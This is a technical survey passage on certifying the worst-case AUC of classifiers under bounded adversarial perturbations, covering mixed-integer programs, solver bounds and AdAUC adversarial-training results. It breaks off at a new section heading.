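Rudin and Wang (2018), in *Direct Learning to Rank and Rerank*, show that a mixed-integer program that trains a model by maximising a ranking metric has to count ties as mistakes. If ties earned full credit, a model that gave every example the same score would look perfect. An attacker faces a fixed model and cannot create ties at will, so any of the three conventions for ties gives a sensible program. Counting ties as lost gives the lowest value, which is also a valid lower bound for the other two.

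Giving ties half credit in the linear program requires two indicators for each pair, each weighted one half. One is 0 when the positive scores the same as or lower than the negative, and the other is 0 only when it scores strictly lower. The second indicator requires a strict inequality, which solvers cannot handle directly. Kurtz suggests the standard remedy of replacing "greater than zero" with "at least ε" for a very small ε.

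Rounding errors can also break ties. In standard computer arithmetic, 0.80 − 0.70 comes out slightly above 0.10 and 0.60 − 0.50 slightly below it, so the same test can give different results for two equal gaps. Converting the scores to whole numbers first, here by multiplying by 100 and rounding, avoids the problem.

### Finding the reach

The program takes the reach of every example as given. How difficult it is to calculate depends on the model.

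For a linear model in which every feature may change by at most ε, the reach is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, because the attacker can move every feature by ε against the sign of its weight. If ε instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, the reach is ε times the Euclidean length of the weight vector. In the earlier example, with weights of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2 and ε = 0.1, this lowers the reach from 0.1 to about 0.062. Both cases follow a general rule in Kurtz that the reach equals the permitted size of the change times a matching measure of the weights, called the dual norm.

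Under these limits, the attacker can change every example's score by the same maximum amount, unless some features are already close to the edge of their valid range. For logistic regression, this is true of the weighted sum but not of the probability calculated from it, which changes less near 0 and 1. Since AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it is simplest to run the program on the weighted sums.

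Neural networks have no such formula, and the reach can differ for every example. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles*, restate a result on networks built from ReLU units, a common component that replaces negative values with zero. Given a box of allowed inputs and a target range for the outputs, it is NP-hard to decide whether any input in the box produces an output in that range. No known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Exact reach is therefore hard to compute for large networks, even for one example.

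One alternative is to search for a damaging change. *AdAUC* (2022), a paper on training models for AUC with attacked examples, describes the usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD changes the input in small steps and, after each one, brings it back within the allowed distance of the original.

The alternative is to calculate an upper bound on the true reach, which some networks are designed to make easy. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the output never changes by more than the input does, so an attack that moves an input by at most ε moves its score by at most ε. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) uses this property to derive a guaranteed AUC when the attacker may alter every example. At worst, the two classes' scores move towards each other by a total of 2ε.

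Lee and colleagues obtain a limit on reach for any model through randomised smoothing, which averages the model's scores over many noisy copies of an input. In the molecule experiment, each feature kept its value with probability 0.8 and flipped otherwise. If an attacker flips one feature, the share of copies showing its original value falls from 80% to 20%. In the worst case, a score of 0.90 comes from all the copies in this group and half of the others. After the attack, these contribute 0.20 and 0.40, so the score cannot fall below 0.60. By the same calculation, a score of 0.80 could fall to 0.20 and a score of 0.40 to 0.10. The limit on reach is therefore 0.30 for a score of 0.90, 0.60 for 0.80 and 0.30 for 0.40.

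A limit that holds for every model can be very loose for a particular one. Lee and colleagues could also compute the exact worst case because they used decision trees in which each feature appears at most once. Changes in one branch of such a tree do not affect the other, so the method works up from the leaves, finding the best way to divide the permitted flips between the branches at each node. On a scale from 0 to 1, the exact worst-case scores differed from the general limits by an average of 0.358 for one flipped feature and 0.402 for two.

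Their unsmoothed decision tree had almost no protection. Flipping a single feature was always enough to move a positive's score to 0 or a negative's score to 1. The smoothed tree kept a higher AUC than the unsmoothed tree throughout the experiment.

### Sorting the pairs in advance

Once the reach of every example is known, it is easy to work out which alterations would reverse each pair. Let g be the original gap, s_i − t_j. Counting ties as lost, there are six possibilities:

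| What it takes to lose the pair | Size of the gap | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: already lost | g ≤ 0 | p_ij = 0 |
| Altering the positive | r_j < g ≤ r_i | p_ij ≥ 1 − z_i |
| Altering the negative | r_i < g ≤ r_j | p_ij ≥ 1 − z_j |
| Altering either one | 0 < g ≤ the smaller reach | p_ij ≥ 1 − z_i − z_j |
| Altering both | the larger reach < g ≤ r_i + r_j | p_ij ≥ 1 − z_i and p_ij ≥ 1 − z_j |
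| Impossible: never lost | g > r_i + r_j | p_ij = 1 |

If altering either example is enough, setting z_i or z_j to 1 lowers the right side of the constraint to 0, so p_ij can fall to 0. Altering both lowers the right side to −1, but p_ij cannot be negative, so the attacker gains nothing more from the second alteration for this pair.

A pair that needs both alterations has two constraints. Altering only the positive relaxes the first, but the second still requires p_ij ≥ 1, so the pair still counts as correctly ranked. The constraints allow p_ij to be 0 only when z_i and z_j are both 1.

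These constraints replace the big-M constraint, so the program no longer needs M. Its objective and budget stay the same. Pairs that are already lost add nothing to the objective, and pairs that are never lost add a fixed amount, so neither kind needs a variable.

The remaining pair variables no longer have to be restricted to integers. Once every z is 0 or 1, each right side in the table is an integer no greater than 1. The smallest allowed p_ij is therefore 0 or 1, and minimising the objective sets p_ij to that value. Only the n + m variables for examples must be restricted to integers. With 50 positives and 950 negatives, this reduces the number of integer variables from 48,500 to 1,000.

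The big-M version does not allow the same simplification. If a pair has a gap of 0.30 and each example has a reach of 0.14, the attacker can narrow the gap only to 0.02, so the pair always survives. But if p_ij could be a fraction, the big-M constraint with M = 0.30 would allow p_ij = 0.02/0.30, or about 0.07, and the program would count the pair as almost completely lost.

To give ties half credit, the program includes each pair twice, with a weight of one half each time. One copy uses the table as it stands. The other swaps "<" and "≤" throughout the gap column and replaces ">" with "≥", so that a tie counts as a surviving pair. No small ε is needed because the comparisons take place before the solver starts.

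### The ten scores with a reach of 0.14

Suppose the attacker can move any of the ten scores by at most 0.14. Altering the positive in a pair can then close the gap by as much as altering the negative. Altering either one can reverse a pair with a gap below 0.14, but reversing a pair with a gap between 0.14 and 0.28 requires altering both. No gap is exactly 0.14 or 0.28, so we can ignore ties.

| Positive | Negative 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
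|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | both | never | never | never | never | never |
| 0.80 | either | never | never | never | never | never |
| 0.60 | already lost | either | both | never | never | never |
| 0.40 | already lost | already lost | either | either | both | never |

Of the 21 pairs that start in the right order, four lose that order if the attacker alters either member, three lose it only if the attacker alters both, and 14 never lose it. The program needs ten integer variables, one for each example, and seven others, one for each pair that can lose its order.

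If the attacker can alter only one example, the best target is the positive at 0.40. Its score drops to 0.26, below the negatives at 0.35 and 0.30, and AUC falls to 19/24, or 0.792. Altering any other example reverses at most one pair. The positive at 0.90, which was the best target when scores could move freely, can drop only to 0.76 and still outranks all six negatives.

With a budget of two, the lowest AUC is 18/24, or 0.75. Six attacks reach it. Five alter the positive at 0.40 and one other example. The sixth alters the positive at 0.60 and the negative at 0.35. Each of these two alterations reverses one pair on its own, but together they reverse three, because the pair formed by the two examples reverses only when both are altered.

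Overlap can also reduce the combined effect of two alterations. Altering the positive at 0.40 reverses two pairs, and altering the negative at 0.35 reverses one, but altering both reverses only two because the negative's pair is one of the positive's two.

Each further alteration can reverse one more pair until the budget reaches six, when all seven vulnerable pairs are reversed and AUC is 14/24, or 0.583. More alterations cannot lower AUC further, because the remaining 14 pairs cannot be reversed. This minimum is the small-sample counterpart of the guarantee for 1-Lipschitz networks, which also assumes that the attacker may alter every example. Limiting the number of altered examples gives a better guarantee only if the budget is too small to reverse all the vulnerable pairs.

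### Whether the problem is hard

Under free movement, a short search over ways to split the budget finds the exact minimum AUC without a solver. Limited reach may make the problem harder, but the published results do not show how hard it is.

The closest known problem is maximum k-vertex cover, which is to choose the k vertices of a graph that touch the most edges. Here each vertex is an example, and an edge joins two examples if altering either one is enough to misrank the pair. The graph is bipartite because each pair has one example from each class. If no other pairs are vulnerable, the attack is an instance of this problem.

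*Reducing the rank of a matroid* (2012) proves that this problem is NP-hard on bipartite graphs and points out a flaw in an earlier argument for the same result. *A polynomial time approximation schema for MAX k-VERTEX COVER in bipartite graphs* (2019) gives a method that can get arbitrarily close to the best answer, with a running time that is polynomial in the size of the graph for any fixed accuracy.

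The same paper identifies an easy case, in which all dots in the same class touch the same number of lines. Any k dots from the class with more lines per dot are then an optimal choice. A perfect ranking under free movement meets this condition, so the attacker should take all k examples from the smaller class, as found earlier.

However, the hardness result covers all bipartite graphs, and scores can produce only some of them. Which alterations reverse a pair depends only on the order of the 2(n + m) original and altered scores. With 50 positives and 50 negatives, there are 200 scores, and 200 distinct numbers can be arranged in fewer than 10^375 orders. But there are 2^2500 possible bipartite graphs between the two classes, which is more than 10^752. Almost all of these graphs therefore cannot arise from an attack on AUC, and the hard cases may be among those that cannot.

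### How a solver proves that no attack does worse

A failed search for a better attack proves very little because, as Lee and colleagues note, another technique might find one that the first missed. While a mixed-integer solver searches for damaging attacks, it also computes a solver bound, which here is a floor that no attack within the budget can push AUC below. If the best attack found so far lowers AUC to this floor, it is the worst case.

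The floor comes from relaxation. If the program may alter examples partially, with a z of 0.4 for instance, every real attack is still available, along with many unreal ones. The minimum over this larger set can't be higher than the true minimum. How close it comes depends on how the constraints are written. For the ten scores with a reach of 0.14, the relaxations give these floors before any further search:

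| Version of the program | Floor for k = 1 | Floor for k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Big-M, with M = 1 for every pair | 0.303 | 0.269 |
| Big-M, with M equal to each pair's gap | 0.713 | 0.595 |
| Pairs sorted in advance | 0.792 | 0.750 |
| True minimum | 0.792 | 0.750 |

All three floors are valid, but only the last proves that the attacks already found are the best possible.

For the ten scores, the proof can be done by hand. Suppose the attacker can reverse the pair formed by the positive at 0.40 and the negative at 0.35 without altering any example. Six vulnerable pairs remain. Three of them reverse if the attacker alters either member: 0.80 with 0.70, 0.60 with 0.50, and 0.40 with 0.30. The other three reverse only if the attacker alters both members, so each requires altering one particular example: the positive at 0.90 for one pair, the negative at 0.35 for another, and the negative at 0.20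 for the third. No example appears in more than one of these six requirements. Each alteration can therefore satisfy at most one of them, and an attacker who alters k examples reverses at most k + 1 pairs. AUC cannot fall below 19/24 for one alteration or 18/24 for two.

The first relaxation's lower bound on AUC can be loose. Suppose two positives score 0.80 and 0.79, two negatives score 0.60 and 0.59, the reach is again 0.14, and the budget is two. Reversing any of the four pairs requires altering both of its examples, so an attacker can reverse only one pair, which leaves AUC at 0.75. The relaxation allows all four examples to be half-altered and counts every pair as half lost, so its lower bound is 0.50.

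The solver then splits the problem into two cases, a step called branching. In one case the attacker alters the positive at 0.80, and in the other leaves it alone. Solving the relaxation again leaves at least 2.67 surviving pairs in both cases. The true number must be whole, so at least three pairs survive. AUC therefore cannot fall below 0.75, the value reached by the attack already found. On larger problems a solver may need to split the cases many times, but the reasoning is the same.

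If the solver runs out of time, its lower bound on the AUC is still useful. If the best attack found gives an AUC of 0.78 and the lower bound is 0.74, the true minimum lies between the two, and no allowed attack can push the AUC below 0.74. Better constraints mainly raise the lower bound. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) found this in a related problem, where tighter relaxations improved the guarantees but did not help find the best attack.

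The guarantee also depends on the reach supplied to the program. Suppose the program uses a reach of 0.06, estimated by a gradient search, when the true reach is 0.14. For a budget of one, the solver would report a minimum AUC of 0.833, but an attacker could lower it to 0.792. If the true reach is 0.06 and the program uses a proven limit of 0.14, the reported floor of 0.792 is too pessimistic but still holds. A certificate therefore needs either the exact reach of every example or an upper bound on it.

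## What exact solvers have managed on related problems

A solver finishes the ten-score program almost instantly. It is less clear how well it would handle thousands of examples, because most published integer programs with pairwise indicators train models instead of attacking them. Training searches over the model's weights with the examples fixed, while the attack keeps the model fixed and searches over which examples to alter. A few studies use integer programs for attacks, but on targets other than AUC.

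### Buffered AUC

Shiina and colleagues used an integer program to train scoring systems, which are linear models whose points can be added up by hand. The CHADS2 score for stroke risk, for example, gives two points for an earlier stroke and one for each of four other risk factors.

Maximising AUC directly is difficult because the pairwise indicator jumps between 0 and 1, so a small change in the weights usually doesn't change it, and the optimisation program would need a 0/1 variable for every pair. Shiina and colleagues therefore maximise buffered AUC, which also takes account of the gap in each pair (the positive's score minus the negative's). Buffered AUC is the share of pairs left after removing pairs in order of gap, smallest first, until the removed pairs have an average gap of zero.

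In the ten-score data, the three wrongly ordered pairs have gaps of −0.30, −0.10 and −0.10. Adding the next four gaps, one of 0.05 and three of 0.10, brings the total to −0.15, and adding three-quarters of a pair with a gap of 0.20 brings it to zero. This removes 7.75 of the 24 pairs, so buffered AUC is 0.677, while AUC is 0.875. Buffered AUC never exceeds AUC, because the removed pairs include every wrongly ordered one.

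The equivalent formula is

buffered AUC = 1 − min over γ > 0 of (1 / nm) × (sum of max(0, 1 − gap/γ) over all pairs).

If the weights can take any value, rescaling them has the same effect as changing γ, so the program can set γ to 1. The penalty for each pair is then max(0, 1 − gap), which needs only one continuous variable and one linear constraint. The only integer variables are the weights and the choice of questions. With whole-number weights, the rescaling is no longer exact, so the program maximises a value that can fall below the true buffered AUC.

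Shiina and colleagues solved these programs in 10 to 113 seconds on average, using Gurobi 12.0.1 on an Apple M1 computer. They report no time limits or remaining gaps between the best solution and the solver bound. Their four data sets had between 470 and 48,842 examples, but they gave the solver random samples of 300, which contain at most 22,500 pairs. The method had the highest average test AUC on three of the data sets. On the fourth, a bank's marketing records, it averaged 0.634, against 0.686 for a stepwise method that used all the training data. They suggest that sampling was the likely cause. Sampling would be a bigger problem for an attack, because a lower bound on the attacked AUC of 300 examples is not a lower bound for the full data set.

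Buffered AUC does not make the attack easier either. Training minimizes each pair's loss, so a continuous variable with only a lower limit takes the correct value. An attacker maximizes the loss, so the same variable would rise without limit unless the program added 0/1 variables to cap it. The attack also has less need of a substitute for AUC, since its exact pairwise indicators can already be continuous variables.

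### Training with the exact indicator

Chang (2012), in *Integer Optimization Methods for Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis, kept the exact indicator. Each pair has a 0/1 variable that can equal 1 only if the positive outscores the negative by at least a small ε. Chang ran the program on ten random training sets from each of six data sets, mostly with Gurobi 3.0, and compared it with three approximate methods:

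| Data set | Training examples | Time limit | Mean time to last improvement | Mean training AUC, exact program | Best approximate method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver Disorders | 172 | 1 hour | 33 minutes | 0.754 | 0.743 |
| ROC Flexibility | 250 | not needed | 3 minutes | 0.806 | 0.721 |
| FourClass | 431 | 3 hours | 84 minutes | 0.832 | 0.832 |
| SVMGuide1 | 700 | 3 hours | 59 minutes | 0.992 | 0.992 |
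| Abalone | 1,000 | 7 hours | 103 minutes | 0.915 | 0.915 |
| MAGIC | 1,000 | 10 hours | 344 minutes | 0.845 | 0.845 |

The solver proved its answer optimal in all ten runs on ROC Flexibility and in none of the 50 runs on other data sets. ROC Flexibility is an artificial data set designed so that different methods give different results, and its 500 examples include only 20 distinct ones, which probably made it easier to solve. In two runs on SVMGuide1, logistic regression found a higher training AUC than the solver did in three hours. Chang points out that the solver's bound can show how close an unfinished run is to the optimum, but does not report the bounds.

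The relaxation helps explain the missing proofs. If every weight is zero, all the scores are equal, but a fractional pair variable can be as high as 1 − ε. The solver therefore starts with a bound that allows an AUC of almost 1, whatever the data. Chang's constraint is in effect a big-M constraint with M equal to 1, and according to the thesis, larger values weaken the relaxation further. Sorting the pairs in advance removes M from the attack program, but this does not work in training, where a score can take any value in a range.

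Choosing ε, which the attack program does not need, was also difficult. On ROC Flexibility, lowering ε from 0.00001 to 0.000001 reduced the mean training AUC from 0.806 to 0.789, because the solver could not reliably distinguish such a small number from zero.

### Exact AUC with two or three features

Zhou and Skiena (2023) proved in *Does It Pay to Optimize AUC?* that finding the linear model with the highest AUC is NP-complete when the number of features can grow. For a fixed number of features, they gave an exact algorithm that uses no integer programming.

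With two features, only the direction of the weight vector matters. As this direction rotates, each positive–negative pair changes order at one slope. The algorithm sorts these slopes, calculates AUC once, and steps through them, updating the AUC for one pair at a time. This is fast even for millions of pairs. But with d features, the running time grows roughly as the number of pairs to the power d − 1. For 90,000 pairs and ten features, that is more than 10^44 steps.

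Zhou and Skiena compressed 50 real data sets to two and three dimensions and compared the exact optimum with seven other methods. The strongest standard method was logistic regression with extra weight on the rare class. In two dimensions, the exact optimum beat it significantly on 17 of the 50 training sets but only 11 of the test sets. In three dimensions, the exact optimum beat it on four training sets. Much of the gain from exact training did not carry over to new examples. An attacker does not face this problem, because AUC is measured on the same examples the attacker alters.

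Solvers and computers have improved greatly since Chang's experiments, and researchers have had more success with related ranking problems. *Synthesizing Scoring Functions for Rankings Using Symbolic Gradient Descent* (2024) uses an integer program to find a linear score that reproduces a given ranking. The program ran orders of magnitude faster than a method guaranteed to run in polynomial time, so worst-case complexity can be a poor guide to solution times. Exact AUC optimization remains difficult, and in January 2026 Shiina and colleagues still listed an exact method for scoring systems as future work.

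Training on large data sets mostly relies on surrogate losses, smooth functions that replace the indicator. *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power* (2026) explains that a quadratic loss can be computed from each class's mean score and mean squared score, without listing the pairs. Other common losses generally lack this shortcut. The quadratic loss also does not give the exact number of reversed pairs, which a worst-case guarantee for AUC requires.

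### Fooling an ensemble

For each of many attacked data points, Kurtz solved the program for fooling an ensemble of linear classifiers. Kurtz built ensembles of 15 classifiers one at a time, training each new one on data attacked to fool the earlier ones.

The solver was Gurobi 9.1.1, with a limit of 7,200 seconds for each program. With each change limited by Euclidean distance, training with the exact attack took less than a second on 200 random points with five features. It took up to 31 seconds on 699 breast cancer records and up to 1,109 seconds on 1,797 images of handwritten digits. The slowest case involved about 20,000 programs, each with at most 14 binary variables, so each took roughly a twentieth of a second. An attack on AUC is a single program with an integer variable for every example, so these times are little help in predicting how long it would take.

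The size of the permitted change affected training time more than the number of points did. On the digit images, doubling it from 0.25 to 0.5 raised the training time from 41 to 1,109 seconds. A heuristic attack, which moves the point in a weighted average of the directions that fool each classifier, took 27 seconds at the smaller size and 24 at the larger. Before each attack, Kurtz removes the classifiers that no permitted change could fool. Larger changes leave more classifiers in the program, which may account for much of the extra time. An attack on AUC should also take longer as the permitted change grows, because more pairs become vulnerable.

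Kurtz also tried replacing the count of fooled classifiers with the hinge loss, which has the same shape as the penalty for a pair in buffered AUC. Maximising this loss was slower than solving the exact problem. On the random points, with changes to each feature limited to 0.5, training took 10.9 seconds instead of 3.0.

### Manipulating college rankings

*Computing Manipulations of Ranking Systems* (Gertler, Mackin and colleagues, 2015) studies rankings based on a weighted sum of features, such as the *U.S. News* college ranking. It covers manipulation by the agency that chooses the weights and by a college that changes its own features.

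Finding the weights that give a chosen college its best or worst possible rank is NP-hard, but an integer program has solved the problem for 102 colleges and 15 features. The program has a 0/1 variable for each rival college, recording whether it ranks above the chosen one. With any non-negative weights allowed, the free solver GLPK took 3.2 seconds on average, and Yale could rank anywhere from 1st to 68th. When the weights had to keep their published order of importance, Yale's range narrowed to 1st to 3rd.

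Requiring Harvard, Yale and Princeton to stay in the top ten raised the average solve time to 266 seconds. This rule needs indicators comparing each of the three with every other college, so the program has about four times as many 0/1 variables and takes 84 times as long. Gertler and colleagues report no time limits or remaining gaps.

A college that knows the weights has a much easier task. It should spend its whole budget on the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. The attack on AUC is similar in that the model is fixed and the attacker can work out the best change to each example separately. But neither result shows how hard that attack is. The NP-hardness result concerns the choice of weights, and the single-college result does not cover finding the best combination of k examples to alter.

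### Larger data sets

The number of pairs is a problem for both training and attack. With 100 positives and 900 negatives there are 90,000 pairs, four times as many as in the largest sample that Shiina and colleagues could have given their solver. With ten times as many examples, 1,000 positives and 9,000 negatives, there are a hundred times as many pairs, or 9 million.

Sorting the pairs in advance removes those that are already lost or can never be lost. How many remain depends on the reach. Suppose the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, AUC is 0.95 and every example has the same reach:

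| | 100 positives, 900 negatives | 1,000 positives, 9,000 negatives |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 90,000 | 9,000,000 |
| Vulnerable pairs, reach of 0.1 | about 1,500 | about 147,000 |
| Vulnerable pairs, reach of 0.5 | about 11,200 | about 1.1 million |
| Integer variables | 1,000 | 10,000 |

To find the vulnerable pairs, the attacker can sort the negatives by score and, for each positive, check only those within twice the reach below it. This avoids checking all 9 million pairs.

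Counting losses for each positive instead of each pair can shrink the program further. Let L_i be the number of pairs that positive i loses. The program then maximises the sum of the L_i. If altering either example would reverse a pair, the pair adds at most 1 to L_i and at most z_i + z_j. If both must be altered, it adds at most z_i and at most z_j. Choosing one of these limits for each vulnerable pair and adding them up gives a valid constraint on L_i.

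There are too many possible sums to include them all, so the solver starts with a few and adds others only when its current solution violates them. In the ten-score data with a reach of 0.14, the positive at 0.40 has three vulnerable pairs. Its pairs with the negatives at 0.35 and 0.30 reverse if either example in the pair is altered, but its pair with the negative at 0.20 reverses only if both are. Suppose the relaxation half-alters this positive, leaves the negatives alone and counts two pairs as lost. The smallest limits for the three pairs are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which add up to 1, so at most one pair can be lost. The solver then adds the constraint that this solution violates.

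Leaving constraints out only gives the attacker more freedom, so the lower bound on AUC is valid at every stage. Once the relaxation's solution satisfies all of these constraints, the bound is as high as if every vulnerable pair had its own variable. However, the relaxation must be solved many times, and Shiina and colleagues warn that methods which need repeated calculations can slow integer programs considerably.

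A greedy search, which alters the most damaging example at each step, can find a good attack much faster. If every vulnerable pair needs only one alteration, the search reverses at least 63% as many pairs as the best attack, by a classical result on coverage problems.

That guarantee does not hold when some pairs need two alterations to reverse. In the earlier example with positives at 0.80 and 0.79, negatives at 0.60 and 0.59 and a budget of two, no single alteration reverses a pair, so the greedy search has no basis for choosing which examples to alter. It might alter both positives and leave AUC at 1, although altering one positive and one negative would lower it to 0.75. Trying swaps between altered and unaltered examples afterwards would find the better attack.

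The solver's lower bound on AUC shows how much further a better attack than the greedy one could lower it. With 9 million pairs, a gap of 0.001 between the greedy attack's AUC and the bound means a better attack might misrank up to 9,000 more pairs, but few users of AUC need more precision. If the gap is large, the greedy attack might be weak or the relaxation might be loose, and the solver has to keep branching to find out which.

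## Experiments on neural networks and the defences they tested

The mixed-integer program takes as input how far an attacker can move each example's score. Computing this exactly is infeasible for large neural networks, so researchers use gradients to search for damaging changes. Their experiments usually let the attacker alter every test example slightly, so they measure the effect of small changes when the number of altered examples is unlimited.

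### Following gradients through a ranking

AUC has no useful gradient for an attack to follow, because a tiny change to an image usually leaves every pair in the same order. Attacks therefore use a surrogate loss, as training does, that varies smoothly with the gap between the positive's score and the negative's. A common choice is the square loss, (1 − gap)². In the ten-score data, the positive at 0.40 is 0.05 above the negative at 0.35, which gives a loss of 0.9025. Lowering the positive to 0.39 does not change the order, but it raises the loss to 0.9216, so the loss measures progress towards reversing the pair.

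By the chain rule, a pixel's effect on the loss is its effect on the score multiplied by the score's effect on the loss. At each step, PGD moves every pixel by a fixed amount in whichever direction raises the loss. *AdAUC* uses typical settings for its training attack, with up to ten steps of 2/255 and no pixel ending more than 8/255 from its original value on a scale from 0 to 1.

Random changes lower AUC much less than adversarial changes of the same size. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, built PGD attacks using a group of detectors and tested them on a detector left out of the group. The attacks removed 65% to 87% of the detectors' original AUC, while random noise with the same maximum pixel change removed 10% to 16%.

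### Attacking every image

The fullest results for AUC come from *AdAUC*, which used unbalanced, "long-tailed" (LT) versions of three standard image sets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and MNIST contains handwritten digits. In the LT versions, class sizes shrink exponentially until the rarest class has a hundredth as many images as the most common. Half of the classes count as positive and half as negative, which gives about one positive for every nine negatives.

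The experiments compare cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, with a loss designed for AUC. They use each loss with ordinary training and with adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. PGD-10 and PGD-20 are the PGD attack run for 10 and 20 steps, and AutoAttack is a standard combination of several attacks.

| Data | Loss | Training | Clean AUC | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
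|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | Cross-entropy | Ordinary | 0.7264 | 0.0206 | 0.0044 | 0.0082 |
| CIFAR-10-LT | Cross-entropy | Adversarial | 0.6833 | 0.4417 | 0.4319 | 0.4384 |
| CIFAR-10-LT | AUC | Ordinary | 0.7885 | 0.1892 | 0.0064 | 0.0740 |
| CIFAR-10-LT | AUC | Adversarial | 0.7528 | 0.5309 | 0.5283 | 0.5291 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | Cross-entropy | Ordinary | 0.6382 | 0.0159 | 0.0110 | 0.0123 |
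| CIFAR-100-LT | Cross-entropy | Adversarial | 0.6198 | 0.2767 | 0.2681 | 0.2712 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | AUC | Ordinary | 0.6462 | 0.1818 | 0.1214 | 0.1313 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | AUC | Adversarial | 0.6313 | 0.4234 | 0.4065 | 0.4122 |
| MNIST-LT | Cross-entropy | Ordinary | 0.9736 | 0.0010 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 |
| MNIST-LT | Cross-entropy | Adversarial | 0.9547 | 0.8824 | 0.8816 | 0.8818 |
| MNIST-LT | AUC | Ordinary | 0.9904 | 0.4419 | 0.3913 | 0.4026 |
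| MNIST-LT | AUC | Adversarial | 0.9852 | 0.9347 | 0.9323 | 0.9311 |

An AUC of 0.0206 means that the attack put about 98% of pairs of positive and negative examples in the wrong order. The attacked network still separates the classes almost perfectly, but it scores negative examples above positive ones.

The defence works well on MNIST-LT, where AUC stays above 0.93. On CIFAR-10-LT it prevents the inversion but leaves an AUC of 0.53, about what random scores would give. Most of the improvement there comes from adversarial training, which raises the attacked AUC of the cross-entropy network from 0.02 to 0.44. Switching to the AUC loss adds another 0.09. On CIFAR-100-LT the switch adds 0.15, but the attacked AUC reaches only 0.42.

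In 11 of the 12 rows, AUC is higher under AutoAttack than under PGD-20, although AutoAttack is meant to be a tougher test. This is probably because AutoAttack is designed to cause wrong labels. Once a score has crossed the decision threshold, pushing it further does not lower accuracy. An attack on accuracy can even raise AUC, as a diagram in *AdAUC* shows. Some of the AUCs in the table may therefore be higher than they would be under an attack designed to disrupt the ranking.

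All of these attacks altered every test image, so the budget was k = n + m. The results set some limits on what an attacker with a smaller budget could achieve, but they do not measure it. If an attacker altered a tenth of the positives and a tenth of the negatives in CIFAR-10-LT against the ordinary cross-entropy network, neither image would change in 81% of pairs, so AUC could fall by at most 0.19, from 0.726 to 0.536. If the attacker picked the images at random and PGD-10 never raised a positive's score or lowered a negative's, the average AUC would be between 0.59 and 0.72. Narrowing that range would require the AUC when only the positives or only the negatives are attacked, which the paper does not report.

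### How AdAUC splits the loss into single examples

*AdAUC* builds on the fact that the square loss can be computed without listing the pairs. If a is the mean score of the positives and b the mean score of the negatives, then

average of (1 − gap)² over all pairs = (1 − a + b)² + variance of the positives' scores + variance of the negatives' scores.

For the ten scores, a is 0.675 and b is 0.358. The three terms are 0.467, 0.037 and 0.039, so the average loss is about 0.54.

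The first term still mixes the two classes, because it contains the square of b − a. *AdAUC* removes the square with an extra variable, α, using the identity

(b − a)² = maximum over α of 2α(b − a) − α².

The maximum is at α = b − a. When a, b and α are fixed, the loss is a sum with one term per example, so training can use small batches of images. Training adjusts a, b and the network's weights to lower the loss, and adjusts α to raise it. This is called a saddle-point problem because the solution is a minimum in some variables and a maximum in others.

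An attacker complicates the order of these steps. The attacker moves after the weights are set but before a, b and α, which gives a minimum over a maximum over a minimum over a maximum, and no standard algorithm handles that well. *AdAUC* therefore subtracts a multiple of each attacked image's squared length from the loss. If the multiple is large enough, the loss becomes concave in the perturbations, and *AdAUC* can use a classical minimax theorem to swap the attacker's maximum with the minimum over a and b. This changes the problem slightly, because the added term penalises the attacker for images with large pixel values.

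The training attack also becomes stronger over time. A stopping rule estimates how much more damage PGD could do within the allowed range. Early in training, the rule lets PGD stop far from convergence. It then tightens until PGD must converge or use all ten steps. On CIFAR-10-LT, this schedule raised the AUC under PGD-10 from 0.4625 to 0.5309. On MNIST-LT, it made almost no difference (0.9395 without it and 0.9347 with it).

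### Whether examples must be attacked together

*AdAUC* justifies this machinery by claiming that an attacker cannot, in general, find the worst perturbations one example at a time. It expresses the claim as an inequality. On one side, each image has a single perturbation, chosen to maximise the total loss over all pairs. On the other, the same image can be perturbed differently in each pair. The paper says that the two sides generally differ.

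If the loss only falls as the gap between a positive example's score and a negative example's score grows, the exact worst case can be found by attacking each example separately. Moving an example's score as far as the attack allows in the harmful direction is worst for all its pairs at once, which is also why the mixed-integer program needs only two possible scores per example. This holds for the square loss in *AdAUC*, which falls until the gap reaches 1, because the scores lie between 0 and 1 and so the gap cannot exceed 1.

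Under the square loss, the slope of the average loss with respect to a positive's score s is −(2/n)(1 − s + b), which depends on the other examples through b, the mean score of the negatives. But the slope only rescales the image's gradient, and PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. As long as the slope is negative, its size has no effect and PGD moves towards a lower score. An attack on the AUC loss then takes the same steps as one that lowers each positive's score and raises each negative's. The algorithm printed in *AdAUC* follows the gradient of an ordinary one-example loss when it perturbs images. The saddle-point form is still useful for updating the network's weights, where the sizes of the gradients matter.

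The argument fails for the square loss if scores have no upper limit. Widening a pair's gap from 3 to 4 raises its loss from 4 to 9. Once a positive scores more than 1 above the negatives' mean, the slope changes sign and PGD raises the positive's score further. The squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − gap)², avoids this problem, and *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power* recommends it for training partly because pairs with a gap above 1 add nothing to the loss. In an attack, however, a positive that outscores every negative by more than 1 would have a gradient of zero, so its score would never move. Attacking the score directly avoids both problems.

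Later work by several of the same researchers is consistent with this. *Revisiting AUC-Oriented Adversarial Training With Loss-Agnostic Perturbations* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses perturbations that do not depend on the training loss. The separation argument suggests that these should be as effective as loss-dependent perturbations when the attacker can alter every example.

Zhang et al. (2023), in *Doubly Robust AUC Optimization against Noisy and Adversarial Samples*, combined adversarial training for AUC with self-paced learning, which starts with easy examples and gradually adds harder ones. They aimed to protect against both noisy data and attacks, and they report that their method was more robust to both than earlier algorithms.

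### One altered image and average precision

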